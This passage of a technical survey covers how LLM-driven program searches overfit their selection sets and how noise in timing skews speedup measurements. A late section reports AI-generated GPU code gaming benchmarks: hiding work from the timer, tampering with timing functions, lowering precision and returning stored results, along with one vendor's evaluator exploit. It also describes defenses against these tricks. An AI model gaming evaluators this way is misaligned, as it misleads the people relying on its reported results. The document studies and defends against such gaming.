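| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

Scoring on a small set inflated GEPA's reported gain but did not reduce its held-out gain, which was about the same with 16 items as with 256. This was probably because scoring fewer items left more of the budget for search, whereas the 256-item runs found only three candidates each. Given 2,250 evaluations on TREC, GEPA accumulated 91 programs with 16 items and 9 with 256, and the held-out gains were again nearly equal (18.5 and 19.0 points). The reported gain overstated the held-out gain by 26.5 points with 16 items and slightly understated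 it with 256.

The MIPROv2 runs show how set size affects selection alone, because MIPROv2 drew almost exactly the same instructions with both set sizes. On TREC, the validation scores rose by 11.2 and 12.1 points, but the program chosen with the larger set had actually improved twice as much. The validation scores alone would not have revealed this difference. In three of the ten 16-item runs across the two tasks, six to nine candidates tied for the top score, and MIPROv2 kept the first, which was the program it had started with.

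This does not cast doubt on GEPA's published results, which come from separate test sets. But Hu and Tang tested only instructions, not code, and scored them as right or wrong. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) provides some evidence that the problem also occurs with code. It examined four search frameworks on ALE, a collection of programming-contest problems with public and private tests, and two of the four overfitted on at least 30 percent of their problems. Exact sizes such as "13 to 20 points" are not reliable estimates for systems code, where a score may be a running time and the noise has other causes.

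### Stricter rules for accepting a change

If most accepted changes are partly luck, it is natural to require more evidence before accepting one. The usual rule, which Hu and Tang call *greedy*, accepts the best candidate if it outscores the incumbent by any amount. They compared it with several stricter rules.

McNemar's test uses only the items that one algorithm gets right and the other gets wrong. An item counts as a win if the candidate is right and a loss if the incumbent is. If the two are equally good, wins and losses are equally likely, and the rule accepts the candidate if the probability of getting at least that many wins by chance is 5 percent or less. On a 16-item test, the smallest gain that passes is five wins and no losses, or 31 percentage points.

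The test that ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, proposes turns the same comparison into a betting game. The player starts with a stake of 1, which grows by half with each win and shrinks by half with each loss:

$$E \leftarrow E \times 1.5 \ \text{ (win)}, \qquad E \leftarrow E \times 0.5 \ \text{ (loss)}$$

The search accepts the candidate once $E$ reaches 20. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the game is fair at best, so the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever growing 20-fold. This bound holds whenever the player stops, which makes the test *anytime-valid*. The evaluator can check the result after every item and save the rest, whereas an ordinary test loses its guarantee if someone keeps checking and stops when the result looks good. The guarantee covers one candidate at a time, so a search that tests 100 useless candidates should still expect up to five false acceptances.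 Seven straight wins bring the stake to only 17, so a candidate needs eight wins to be accepted, or ten if it loses once.

The *Bayes threshold* is the one from the previous section, and a pilot run estimates the typical quality and spread of proposals. *Select-then-confirm* picks the best candidate on one half of the selection set and accepts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half.

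The calibrated rules did better than the greedy rule when each decision was judged separately on new items. With 16 items, the average greedy decision lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points. Compared with the greedy rule, the Bayes threshold did 0.77 points better per decision, and a McNemar test with tuned strictness did 0.68 points better. This was mainly because they accepted less often, in 8 and 6 percent of decisions respectively, compared with 44 percent for the greedy rule. About half of what they accepted was still harmful.

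The advantage disappeared over whole runs on a reused set. The table shows the average held-out gain with 16 selection items and, below that, the accepted changes across all 32 runs. A change counts as harmful if it lowered held-out accuracy.

| | Greedy | McNemar | Bayes threshold | Select-then-confirm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 6.3 | 12.4 | 15.8 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 1.8 | 11.5 | 7.6 |
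| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.5 | −2.3 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 0.0 | −4.3 | 1.1 |
| Changes accepted | 69 | 3 | 50 | 31 |
| Of these, harmful | 19 | 0 | 15 | 5 |

On average, the Bayes threshold ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance and select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points below, but neither difference is statistically significant. McNemar's test accepted almost no changes. None of those it accepted were harmful, but on TREC it missed most of the available gain.

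Several factors probably explain why the stricter acceptance rules showed no clear benefit. Much of the gain on TREC came from the first few changes, and a rule that demands a 31-point lead will usually miss a 10-point improvement. Lock-in already makes later candidates harder to accept, which leaves less for a stricter rule to prevent. The tests' stated error rates also don't hold in a loop that picks the best of four candidates before testing and then reuses the same items. The Bayes threshold depends on the quality of its pilot, and on GSM8K, where it did significantly worse than greedy acceptance, the pilot was a single run. However, the study was too small to rule out a modest benefit. The experimenters calculated that the pooled test of the Bayes threshold could reliably detect only an improvement of 3.2 points or more.

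### Why PACE looks better in its own tests

ZayxShawn reports much more favourable results. The experiments also use small Qwen models that revise their own instructions. They reuse the same 40 items to decide whether to accept each change, then audit each accepted change on 120 separate items. An accepted change counts as a *false commit* if the audit shows no improvement.

In one set-up, the starting instruction contained a deliberately harmful sentence, and removing it was the only large improvement available. Greedy acceptance made about three changes per run, of which 30 to 42 percent were false. PACE made only the correct change in each run. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, both rules gained 57 points. On the 3-billion model, PACE gained 74 points and greedy acceptance 54, but the greedy runs varied so much that five are too few to establish a difference. In another set-up, no large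 improvement was available and the model answered with some randomness. Greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run, 72 to 100 percent of them false, while PACE made fewer than one.

These set-ups are easy for a strict rule. A 57-point improvement on 40 items produces more than twenty net wins, so any sensible test will accept it, and an ordinary paired test with a fixed number of items did as well as PACE. When there is no improvement to find, a rule that rejects everything makes no errors. A moderate improvement among noisy proposals is harder, and ZayxShawn tested that too, using a milder harmful sentence worth about 18 points. PACE gained 14 points and greedy acceptance gained 18, although 17 percent of the greedy changes were false. As in the table above, the strict rule accepted fewer false changes but ended up with a slightly worse program.

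The two studies disagree about how much damage false commits do. In the set-up without a large improvement, greedy acceptance lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 4.9 points over three runs. Hu and Tang saw a similar loss in their exploratory runs, but not in their pre-registered ones. With 16 items, their greedy loops accepted only two or three changes per run, far fewer than ZayxShawn's. One likely reason is that ZayxShawn's model answers at random to some extent. If the same instruction gets a new score each time, an incumbent with a lucky score tends to score lower in the next round, which makes it easier to beat. Even then, false commits were often harmless. On the 3-billion model, all the greedy changes were false, but accuracy did not change.

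The pre-registered comparison of whole runs did not include PACE. In the exploratory runs, Hu and Tang used a related betting test with a variable stake. With 16 items, the test accepted no changes. With 64 items, runs using it gained 16.0 points on TREC with the small model, compared with 17.8 for greedy acceptance. With the larger model, they gained 5.9 points, compared with 15.4 for greedy acceptance. A strict rule therefore makes most sense where each accepted change creates extra work, for instance because an engineer has to review and deploy it. It is a poor choice where the expected improvements are small compared with the smallest difference the selection set can detect.

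### Measuring the gain on items the search never used

Researchers can still measure a loop's progress fairly when it accepts changes greedily. Hu and Tang set aside 64 items that had not been used in any decision and scored only two instructions on them, the starting one and the incumbent after 19 rounds. This takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number that a loop with 16 selection items uses to score its candidates.

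Over 151 such runs, the loop reported scores that were 10.8 points too high on average, with a typical error (root mean square) of 15.5 points. The audit removed the average bias and cut the typical error to 5.7 points. Applying the shrinkage formula to each accepted change, without any new items, removed most of the average bias but left a typical error of 10.7 points. The formula can't correct for luck that the incumbent shares with all its descendants.

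An error of 5.7 points is still nearly as large as the average true gain of 6.2 in those runs. Doubling the audit to 128 items reduced the error only to 4.4, and resolving a gain of a few points would take a few hundred items. The audit is also useful only if it is large compared with the selection set. With 256 selection items, the loop's own report was off by 4.7 points and a 64-item audit by 6.7. The audit has no systematic bias, but at that size its noise outweighs this advantage.

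*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) offers a more elaborate procedure, called SIREN, for choosing one candidate from the shortlist a search produces. Scoring the whole shortlist on a separate pool and reporting the top score would reintroduce the winner's curse, so SIREN splits the pool randomly in two. It uses one half to weight the candidates, giving higher-scoring ones more weight, and the other half to measure how well the weighted choice performs. It repeats this with ten splits and averages the results. To estimate the uncertainty, it randomly reweights the test items many times, which captures their effects on both the measurement and the choice.

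In tests with eleven models on law and math questions, the plain top score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value, and SIREN was within 0.2 points of it. But the reference is the expected score of SIREN's own weighted choice, which weights the candidates almost evenly. Each weight is proportional to $\exp(\text{score})$ with scores between 0 and 1, so if two candidates score 40 and 30 percent, the better one gets a weight of only 52.5 percent. The reference is therefore close to the average of the shortlist, and a good winner should beat it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gap comes from the difference between weighting candidates and picking one winner. They also tested a version that picks a single winner on one half of the pool and scores it on the other. Its results were only 0.7 to 0.9 points below the plain top score, and this gap is a better estimate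 of how much the reuse itself added.

The even weights are there because a rule that always picks the single best candidate can switch winners after a tiny change in the scores, and the usual formulas for uncertainty fail at such jumps. In a simulation with near-ties, intervals contained the true value 89.8 percent of the time when the rule picked a single winner, and 93.7 to 96.0 percent of the time when it spread weight across candidates. For a team that wants to measure the one program it will deploy, a plain audit on unused items is still the better choice.

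### How a search can learn the test set from its scores

All these remedies require a supply of unused items. According to older theoretical work, how far a held-out set can be reused without one depends on how much the set's results reveal.

Scores can reveal a lot about the test set. In *The Ladder*, a paper on machine learning competitions, Blum and Hardt (2015) describe an attack on a hidden list of yes-or-no labels. The attacker submits random guesses, keeps those that score above 50 percent, and takes a majority vote among them for each label. With 4,000 labels and 1,000 guesses, the best single guess would score about 52.6 percent because of the ordinary winner's curse. The majority vote would score about 61 percent, although the attacker has learned nothing that would help on other data. Each score reveals a little about the labels, and the vote combines this information. The overestimate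 grows roughly with $\sqrt{k/n}$ for $k$ submissions and $n$ labels, much faster than the $\sqrt{\ln k / n}$ from keeping only the best guess.

Reusing a test set can inflate scores even when no one is trying to game it. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulated analyst with 10,000 random attributes and labels set by coin toss. The analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction on both the training and the held-out data, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. The classifier scored more than 63 percent on the held-out data, although its true accuracy was 50 percent. A language model that reads several earlier programs with their scores and merges their best features does something similar, though nobody seems to have measured how much it gains that way.

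### Limiting what the test set reveals

Dwork and colleagues propose an intermediary called Thresholdout, which alone has access to the held-out set. For each candidate, it compares the average score on the selection set with the average on the held-out set. If the two agree to within a threshold (4 points in their experiment, plus random noise), it returns the selection-set score, which reveals only that the two agree. Otherwise, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. In the coin-toss simulation, Thresholdout prevented the false 63 percent result. In a second simulation with 20 useful attributes, the analyst still found a good classifier.

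The number of candidates that Thresholdout can check grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as few of them overfit. But with the constants in the theorem, guaranteeing results to within 5 points at 95 percent confidence for 1,000 candidates takes about 7 million held-out cases, even with a budget of one. The experiment worked with far looser settings than the proof requires. Thresholdout is therefore reasonable to use in a search with a few dozen workloads, but the guarantee doesn't apply there.

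It also assumes that each case contributes a score between 0 and 1, but running times can fall outside that range. The same paper's SparseValidate avoids this assumption by answering only yes-or-no questions, such as whether a candidate is at least 2 percent faster than the incumbent on the held-out workloads. It stops after a fixed number of yeses. With 100 questions and a limit of two yeses, the chance of a false yes is at most about 5,000 times what it would be for a candidate chosen in advance, so the test must be very strict.

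The Ladder, the method Blum and Hardt's paper is named after, relies on the fact that a competitor mainly needs to know whether a new entry beats their previous best. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls this the leaderboard principle. The Ladder releases a new score only if it exceeds the last released one by a set step, and rounds it to a multiple of that step. With a step of 2 points and a current best of 70, the Ladder returns 70 for a candidate that scores 71.5, and 72 for one that scores 72.6, which makes 72 the new best.

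The protection comes from counting. On a scale from 0 to 1 with a step of 0.05, the released score can rise at most about 20 times, however many candidates the search tries. Everything that the Ladder reveals over 1,000 submissions then fits into about 360 bits. Exact scores on 1,000 test cases could reveal close to 10,000 bits. A search can adapt to a test set only through what it learns about it, so fewer possible answers mean less room to overfit. Blum and Hardt prove that with a suitable step the error is at most of the order

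$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

for $k$ submissions and $n$ test cases, so the number of submissions barely matters. The constants are again discouraging. In the example with a step of 0.05, guaranteeing an error of at most 10 points with 95 percent confidence takes about 50,000 cases.

Blum and Hardt tested the Ladder in simulations and on real data, using a version that sets its own step and releases a score only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference between the two entries. In a simulated majority-vote attack, exact scores became badly biased as submissions accumulated, while the Ladder's bias stayed small. They also replayed 1,785 submissions to a photo-quality contest on the competition platform Kaggle. A few of the top ten entries changed rank, none by more than two places. That contest had little overfitting, so the replay shows that the Ladder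 does little harm, and the evidence that it helps comes from the simulated attack.

Greedy acceptance on a fixed set is something like a Ladder with a tiny step, provided the search uses the scores only to check whether a candidate beats the best so far. Blum and Hardt suggest this as a reason why reusing a test set sometimes does less damage than theory would allow. Most search frameworks use more feedback than this, since they put scores, error messages and failed cases into the next prompt. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) develops an extension, the Frontier Ladder, for feedback with more than a single number. Splitting the search into parallel runs doesn't get around the limit. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test cases that the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds.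 Parallel searches that share a test set and later pool their results are much like one participant with several accounts.

A deliberately coarse score can therefore protect a test set, but it also hides small improvements from the search. With a step of 1 percent, a 0.7 percent improvement like the one from AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule would look like no improvement, and the search might discard it before a second small gain could lift the total over the step. Splitting the data as Thresholdout does could protect the test set and still guide the search, which would get detailed scores from the selection set and coarse scores only from a separate validation set.

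## Running time as the score

Most of the noise described in the last section came from the choice of test items. Running time adds another kind, because the same program takes a different time on every run, even on the same input. Repeated timing removes some of this variation. The rest remains however often the evaluator runs the program, and a search will select programs that benefit from it.

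### Why the same program takes different times

Programs share a computer with other work. The operating system interrupts them to handle network traffic and scheduled tasks, and background processes compete with them for memory. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that timings on graphics processors (GPUs) vary much more when several jobs share a chip, even if the chip looks nearly idle.

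The processor's speed also changes, because chips lower their clock frequency when they get hot. *The Right Call for Software Benchmarking* (Melis, 2026) gives the example of room temperature, which can stay constant, drift slowly or rise and fall with a thermostat. If an engineer times the old program in the morning and the new one in the afternoon, a change in room temperature can account for part of the difference.

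Running time also depends on what ran just before. A *cache* is a small, fast memory for recently used data, so a second run often finds data there that the first run had to fetch from slower memory. In languages that compile code while the program runs, the first few runs include the compilation. Benchmarks therefore often discard the first runs as warm-up. *Robust benchmarking in noisy environments* (Chen and Revels, 2016) shows that this doesn't always help for small programs in the language Julia. Chen and Revels plotted averages of 10,000 timings each. Some of these averages jumped between two levels, and some drifted upward, with later runs slower than early ones.

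Patterns like these make averaging less effective, because the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of timings only if the timings are independent. Ten thousand timings from one slow spell share the same error, so their average is about as wrong as any one of them.

Melis concludes that nobody can reliably estimate a program's absolute running time without knowing how the machine's hidden state behaves. The difference between two programs in the same experiment is easier to estimate because a hot processor, for example, slows both. An evaluator should therefore time the incumbent again alongside each candidate instead of relying on a stored time. This works only if the hidden state affects both programs about equally. If another job on the machine uses up the memory bandwidth, it will slow a program that moves a lot of data more than one that mostly does arithmetic.

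Melis's decision rule can also return "undecided", and it becomes stricter as the number of programs grows. To name the fastest of 101 programs with 95 percent confidence, it requires 99.95 percent confidence in each of the 100 comparisons between the winner and another program.

### Memory layout

*Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!* (Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues, 2009) is the classic demonstration of a false speedup. Unix systems pass every program a block of text settings, such as the user's name and home directory, and place it in memory ahead of the program's working data. Lengthening an unused setting shifts the working data to different addresses, which changes how it lines up with the processor's caches. In a tiny test program, this often changed the running time by about 33 percent and once by almost 300 percent.

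Mytkowicz and colleagues then tested whether the gcc compiler's O3 optimization level makes programs faster than O2 does. They used 12 standard C programs and varied two things that should not matter: the size of the text settings and the *link order*, the order in which the build process joins the compiled files. For the program perlbench, the measured effect of O3 ranged from an 8 percent slowdown to a 10 percent speedup across 33 link orders. (Another passage of the paper puts the range at 7 and 8 percent.) For lbm, it ranged from a 12 percent slowdown to a 9 percent speedup, depending on the size of the settings. Each measurement was the average of several runs, and repeating the runs gave the same result.

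Those are the extreme cases. In the median program on the newer of two processors, link order changed the result by 2 percentage points and the settings changed it by 1. On the older processor, the figures were 8 and 4. Intel's compiler showed the same problem. The average speedup over all 12 programs still varied by 7 percent across 66 set-ups. Of 88 conference papers from that time with an experimental evaluation, none dealt with the problem satisfactorily, and the median speedup they reported was 10 percent.

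The processors were a Pentium 4 and a Core 2, so the exact sizes of the effects may not apply to current machines. But processors still depend on caches and on circuits that predict a program's next step, and both are sensitive to memory addresses. *STABILIZER* (Curtsinger and Berger, 2013) reports that a bad link order alone made a program up to 57 percent slower.

Curtsinger and Berger also explain why more runs don't help. One compiled program is a single sample from all the possible memory layouts, regardless of how many times it runs. Almost any edit changes the layout, so each candidate in a search is a new sample. Suppose layout alone makes running times vary with a standard deviation of 2 percent. The best of 100 equally good programs will then look about 5 percent faster than average, as in the earlier table, even if the evaluator runs each one a million times.

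Whether that 5 percent is a false gain depends on the user. The newsletter Musings on computer systems distinguishes random noise from *performance instability*, meaning differences that are repeatable but depend on tiny details of the system. A company that ships exactly this compiled program to identical machines will get the speedup. If it recompiles the program next month with one more function, the speedup may disappear, so for most users layout luck is noise. A lightly edited program tends to inherit its parent's luck with test items, but it usually gets a layout of its own, which makes a parent with a lucky layout hard to beat.

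The remedy is to vary the layout deliberately. Mytkowicz and colleagues timed perlbench in 484 set-ups, combining 22 link orders with 22 sizes of the environment variables, and estimated the speedup from O3 at 0.7 ± 0.3 percent. STABILIZER automates the variation by moving a program's functions and data to new random addresses while the program runs, every half second by default, with a median slowdown under 7 percent. Curtsinger and Berger used it to test O3 in a different compiler, LLVM, and could not distinguish its effect from noise across a standard set of benchmarks. A search could vary the layout only for its final candidates, rebuilding each with a few dozen link orders.

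### A timing protocol, step by step

CUDA-L1 is a system that trains a language model to write faster GPU code. (CUDA is Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs.) As in the searches described earlier, the model sees previous programs with their scores, but the training also updates the model itself. The tasks come from KernelBench, a set of 250 GPU workloads with reference programs. A candidate's score is its speedup, the reference program's time divided by the candidate's. Identical programs got noticeably different times, which made the training unstable, so Li and colleagues adopted a strict protocol:

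1. Every evaluation has a GPU to itself. This removes competition from other jobs.
2. Each round runs both the reference and the candidate, in random order. Slow changes such as heating then affect both programs. The random order matters because the second program in a round usually benefits from caches that the first has warmed up, and a fixed order would always give that benefit to the same one.
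3. The rounds continue for 30 minutes, which allows between tens of thousands and a million of them. Brief random disturbances average out.
4. The evaluator divides the speedups from all rounds into seven buckets and averages each bucket. If the variance between the seven averages is above 0.005, it discards the whole evaluation. This catches sessions in which conditions were unstable.
5. The score is the median of the seven averages, so one badly disturbed bucket has little influence.
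6. The evaluator cuts the score to two decimals, always towards 1. A speedup of 1.118 becomes 1.11, and 0.992 becomes 1.00. Apparent gains and losses of less than 1 percent disappear.
7. If a speedup is above 3, or more than twice the previous best, the evaluator measures it again on a second GPU of the same type. It accepts the result only if the two measurements differ by less than 10 percent. Li and colleagues added this because they still saw occasional large speedups that were not real.

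Steps 4 and 5 work well together if each bucket covers its own stretch of time. An outside disturbance, such as a two-minute slowdown in the data center, then spoils only one bucket and has little effect on the median. If the candidate itself stalls in one run out of a hundred, the stalls raise all seven averages, so the median reflects them.

The variance limit of 0.005 is looser than it looks, because it allows a standard deviation of 0.07. For a program about as fast as the reference, the bucket averages can scatter by 7 percent and still pass. The median of seven such averages has a typical error of about 3 percent, three times the precision of the rounding. For a tenfold speedup, the same limit allows a scatter of less than 1 percent, so the check is weakest for small gains, where it matters most.

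Checking results on a second GPU has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues report a median speedup of 1.42, so most candidates never reach the speedup of 3 that triggers this check, and a false gain of 20 percent goes unchecked. Changing the GPU also doesn't help if the same compiled code happens to have a favorable layout, or if the program exploits a flaw in the test.

The protocol is also slow. A search with 1,000 candidates would take 500 hours on one GPU, or about three weeks. Google Cloud advises AlphaEvolve's customers to keep each evaluation to about 10 minutes or less, and to run the full evaluation only for candidates that do well in a quicker check.

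### Mean, median or minimum

An evaluator has to turn many timings into one number, and the choice can decide which program wins. Consider three programs, one steady, one that is sometimes slow and one that is sometimes fast:

| Program | Nine runs in ten | One run in ten | Mean | Median | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 ms | 100 ms | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 95 ms | 200 ms | 105.5 | 95 | 95 |
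| C | 120 ms | 60 ms | 114 | 120 | 60 |

A has the best mean, B the best median and C the best minimum. Which summary is right depends on why the unusual runs were unusual. If B sometimes pauses to clear out unused memory, its users will have to wait for that too, and the mean is the right summary. If a backup job on the test machine caused the slow runs, the mean makes B look slower than it is. C's fast runs might have reused an answer left over from an earlier run, in which case its minimum is a speed that users will almost never see.

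Chen and Revels argue for using the minimum time. In their model, a measured time is the program's ideal time plus delays from sources such as interrupts and other processes. Delays can only add time, so the fastest run is closest to the ideal. If delays occur at a constant rate, the average of many runs approaches the ideal time plus the typical delay. In their Julia benchmarks, the mean and the median jumped between two levels from one trial to the next, while the minimum stayed near one value. Google Cloud similarly recommends warm-up runs and "best-of-N" for timing.

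The argument for using the minimum time assumes that the program does the same work on every run and that nothing makes it run faster than normal. Chen and Revels rule out temporary boosts in clock frequency by fixing the power settings, which an ordinary cloud machine may not allow. For an algorithm that makes random choices, the minimum reflects the run with the luckiest choices. The minimum also keeps falling as the number of runs grows, so a candidate with 30 timings has an unfair advantage over an incumbent with three. Speedup should be calculated from the minimum times rather than taken as the best of several ratios, because the highest ratio may come from a run in which the reference program stalled.

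Even the mean of speedup ratios (reference time divided by candidate time) is biased upward. Suppose two identical programs each take either 90 or 110 milliseconds. The ratio is 1.22 when the reference is slow and the candidate is fast, and 0.82 in the opposite case. These average to 1.02, a 2 percent speedup even though the programs are identical. The final results for CUDA-L1 are means of ratios, collected over 20 minutes per task, and Li and colleagues count only speedups above 1.01 as meaningful. If the two programs' times vary independently with a standard deviation of 10 percent, this bias alone is about 1 percent. Dividing the total reference time by the total candidate time avoids it.

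### When the gain is smaller than the noise

Two studies from July 2026 tested whether published speed benchmarks can detect the improvements they contain. The first, *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), examined three benchmarks in which AI agents try to speed up real open-source projects. Each task has a reference patch, a known improvement to the code. The researchers ran all 740 reference patches three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine, with Intel and AMD processors released between 2019 and 2025.

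| | GSO | SWE-Perf | SWE-fficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 102 | 140 | 498 |
| Median change in running time | −54.2% | −0.03% | −56.0% |
| Median variation between replays (points) | 3.8 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Faster than the original code in all 12 replays | 91 | 48 | 470 |
| Met the benchmark's own rule in all 12 replays | 39 | 11 | 411 |

SWE-Perf had the least noise but the worst results, because its improvements are so small. Chen and colleagues suggest that they are small because SWE-Perf times a project's existing unit tests, which developers wrote to check correctness, while the other two benchmarks use workloads chosen to stress the code in question. SWE-Perf's median also understates the raw change, since it counts only the reduction that a statistical test supports.

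A patch whose true improvement equals one standard deviation of the noise would succeed in all 12 replays only about 13 percent of the time. GSO's low figure in the last row comes instead from its rule, which normally requires a speedup of at least 1.2 on each of a task's tests. Most of its patches were always faster, but a single test below that threshold fails the task.

Chen and colleagues also compared how GSO and SWE-fficiency ranked the eight AI agents with public results on both. The two benchmarks disagreed about which agent was better in 9 of the 28 pairs, and the agent based on GPT-5 came seventh on one and second on the other. GSO counts the tasks on which an agent matches the reference patch. SWE-fficiency uses a harmonic mean, which gives the worst results the most weight. Each agent's ten worst tasks out of 498 had between 58 and 83 percent of the weight in its score. Rescoring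 the SWE-fficiency results by GSO's rule reduced the disagreements from 9 to 6, so the remaining 6 must come from the tasks and the agents' results on them.

They also found that on 384 of 450 tasks with a stable reference patch, at least one of ten public submissions matched or beat the reference. Taking the best of ten favors patches that were measured as faster than they are, an effect known as the winner's curse. With 2 percent noise, the best of ten equal patches looks about 3 percent faster than it is, and several agents' median speed was within 2 percent of the reference. On some of the 384 tasks, the best submission may therefore be slightly slower than the reference it appears to match.

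The second study, *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (Le, Xu and colleagues, 2026), covers short, single-function programs from 1,538 tasks in four benchmarks. Each task has a standard solution and another that the benchmark presents as faster. Two of the benchmarks had timed each program only once. Le and colleagues ran each program 30 times and found that only 94 of the "faster" solutions, or 6 percent, were significantly faster. If the two solutions to every task were equally fast, chance alone would produce about 77 such results at the 5 percent significance level with a one-sided test, or about 38 with a two-sided test.

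Le and colleagues read through 308 of the tasks that showed no difference. In 99, the "faster" solution contained no meaningful change. One, for example, only reordered some conditions. The other 209 had a plausible improvement, but the test inputs were too small to reveal it. With thousands of items, an algorithm whose work grows with the square of the input size easily beats one whose work grows with the cube, but with four items both finish in microseconds. When they tried harder tests written by language models on 1,345 tasks, about a quarter showed a significant improvement.

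### Work that the timer misses

A flaw in the evaluator can also give a slow program a fast time. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced an AI system that it said sped up GPU code by factors of 10 to 100. Within days, outside users found that some of the code was not fast. The system had exploited a flaw in the evaluator, and the company acknowledged the problem and revised its claims.

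CUDA-L1 also produced false speedups. In an early version, 82 of the 250 generated programs did some of their work outside what the timer measured, and the average speedup appeared to be 18-fold. With the evaluator fixed, the reported average is 3.12-fold. Other programs delayed the computation until timing had ended, made the problem smaller or reused stored answers. GitHub users detected the delayed computation. Li and colleagues now have a second language model check the code whenever the score jumps, comparing it with examples of known tricks.

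The most detailed counts come from Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, an Nvidia benchmark of 235 GPU tasks taken from 124 AI models. When they ran their own AI agents on it, their checks rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5 percent. Among these, 259 calculated with less numerical precision than the task required, 134 tampered with the timing functions, 100 hid work from the timer and 67 returned stored results. The checks may have missed other cases.

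Most of the defenses make the evaluator stricter about what it times. It waits for all work to finish before stopping the clock, confirms that the output is a complete result, supplies fresh copies of the input for every run and checks that the timing functions are unchanged. Each submission runs in its own process, and a language model reads the code beforehand. A person reviews any program before it becomes a new baseline. SOL-ExecBench also bans a legitimate technique for running several streams of GPU work side by side, because programs could use it to hide work. Lin and colleagues accept this restriction because they expect the technique to matter little for the large workloads they care about.

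A simpler safeguard is to review suspiciously fast solutions by hand. *PerfArena* (2026), which ranks language models by the speed of their code, flags any solution at least twice as fast as the median of its competitors for manual review. In one case, Claude Opus 5.5 had to simulate the motion of planets in Python. Its solution passed the work to compiled C code and ran 64 times faster than the next best. That speedup would please a user who only wants the answer, but it doesn't measure the model's ability to write fast Python. *PerfArena* acknowledges that the rule can miss shortcuts that save less time.

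### Scoring against a hardware limit

A measured speedup depends on the baseline. On complete neural networks, the programs from CUDA-L1 were on average 2.96 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch code, but only 1.62 times as fast as the same code after PyTorch's own optimizer had improved it. A search can therefore report a large speedup over a weak baseline without producing an especially fast program.

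SOL-ExecBench adds a fixed point, the shortest time in which the hardware could possibly do the job. A task requires a certain number of arithmetic operations and has to move a certain number of bytes, and the chip has a maximum rate for both. The limit, which Lin and colleagues call the "speed of light", is the larger of the two resulting times:

$$T_{\text{limit}} = \max\left(\frac{\text{operations}}{\text{peak operations per second}},\ \frac{\text{bytes moved}}{\text{peak bytes per second}}\right)$$

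If the baseline takes $T_b$ and the candidate takes $T$, the score is

$$S = \frac{T_b - T_{\text{limit}}}{(T - T_{\text{limit}}) + (T_b - T_{\text{limit}})}$$

Suppose the limit is 50 microseconds and the baseline takes 100. A candidate that takes 200 microseconds scores 0.25, one that takes 100 scores 0.5, one that takes 75 scores 0.67, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. The score therefore shows how much room for improvement is left, which a speedup over the baseline does not. In the tests by Lin and colleagues, score and speedup were almost unrelated. A program could be ten times faster than PyTorch and still take more than ten times as long as the limit.

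The score correlates at 0.98 with the share of the possible improvement that a program achieved, while speedup correlates at 0.81. This isn't independent evidence for the score, because the score and the share are the same quantity on different scales. If a program has achieved a share $F$ of the distance from the baseline to the limit, the formula reduces to $S = 1/(2-F)$. This holds at least when both measures use the same program as the baseline, as they apparently did in this comparison.

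The better argument for the limit is that it exposes impossible results. A time below the limit means that either the program or the limit is wrong, and Lin and colleagues treat it as a reason to investigate. The limit can be wrong because their software calculates it from the sizes of the inputs and not their values, so a legitimate program that skips the zeros in a mostly empty table could beat it. The limit also can't expose a program that cheats but whose time stays above it.

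The score still depends on the baseline, which sets the 0.5 mark. Nvidia keeps the baseline programs private and may replace them with faster ones, so scores from different releases may not be comparable. Noise also affects the score more near the limit. In the example, an error of 1 microsecond moves the score by 0.005 near the baseline and by 0.02 near the limit. If the baseline took only 52 microseconds, the same error at the limit would lower the score by a third of a point. Lin and colleagues close a task to new entries once its baseline gets that close to the limit.

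To reduce noise, they control the machine much more tightly than Li and colleagues do. They lock the GPU's clock at 1,500 megahertz, clear the cache before every timed run and average three sets of 50 runs after a warm-up. This takes far less time than a 30-minute window. But real programs run at changing clock speeds, often with their data already in the cache, so the program that is fastest under these conditions may not be the fastest in use.

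### Steadier substitutes for time

Some searches score programs with a deterministic proxy instead of measured running time. Google Cloud recommends such a proxy when direct measurement is noisy or expensive.

The simplest substitute for running time is the number of instructions the processor executes. For a program that makes no random choices, this count barely changes between runs, so even a small reduction is visible. But some instructions take much longer than others. Fetching a number from main memory can take more than a hundred times as long as adding two numbers, yet a search that minimizes the count will accept a change that replaces five additions with one slow fetch. Modern processors also work on several instructions at once, so removing one that would have run in parallel with others may save no time.

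A *static cost model* estimates a program's running time without running it, by adding up a typical duration for each instruction. STOKE, a program that researchers at Stanford published in 2013, used one to search for faster versions of short pieces of machine code. It made random edits and tried too many of them to time each one properly. Its cost model treated instructions as if they ran one after another and ignored most effects of memory, so STOKE used it only to guide the search, then reranked the best candidates by their actual running times.

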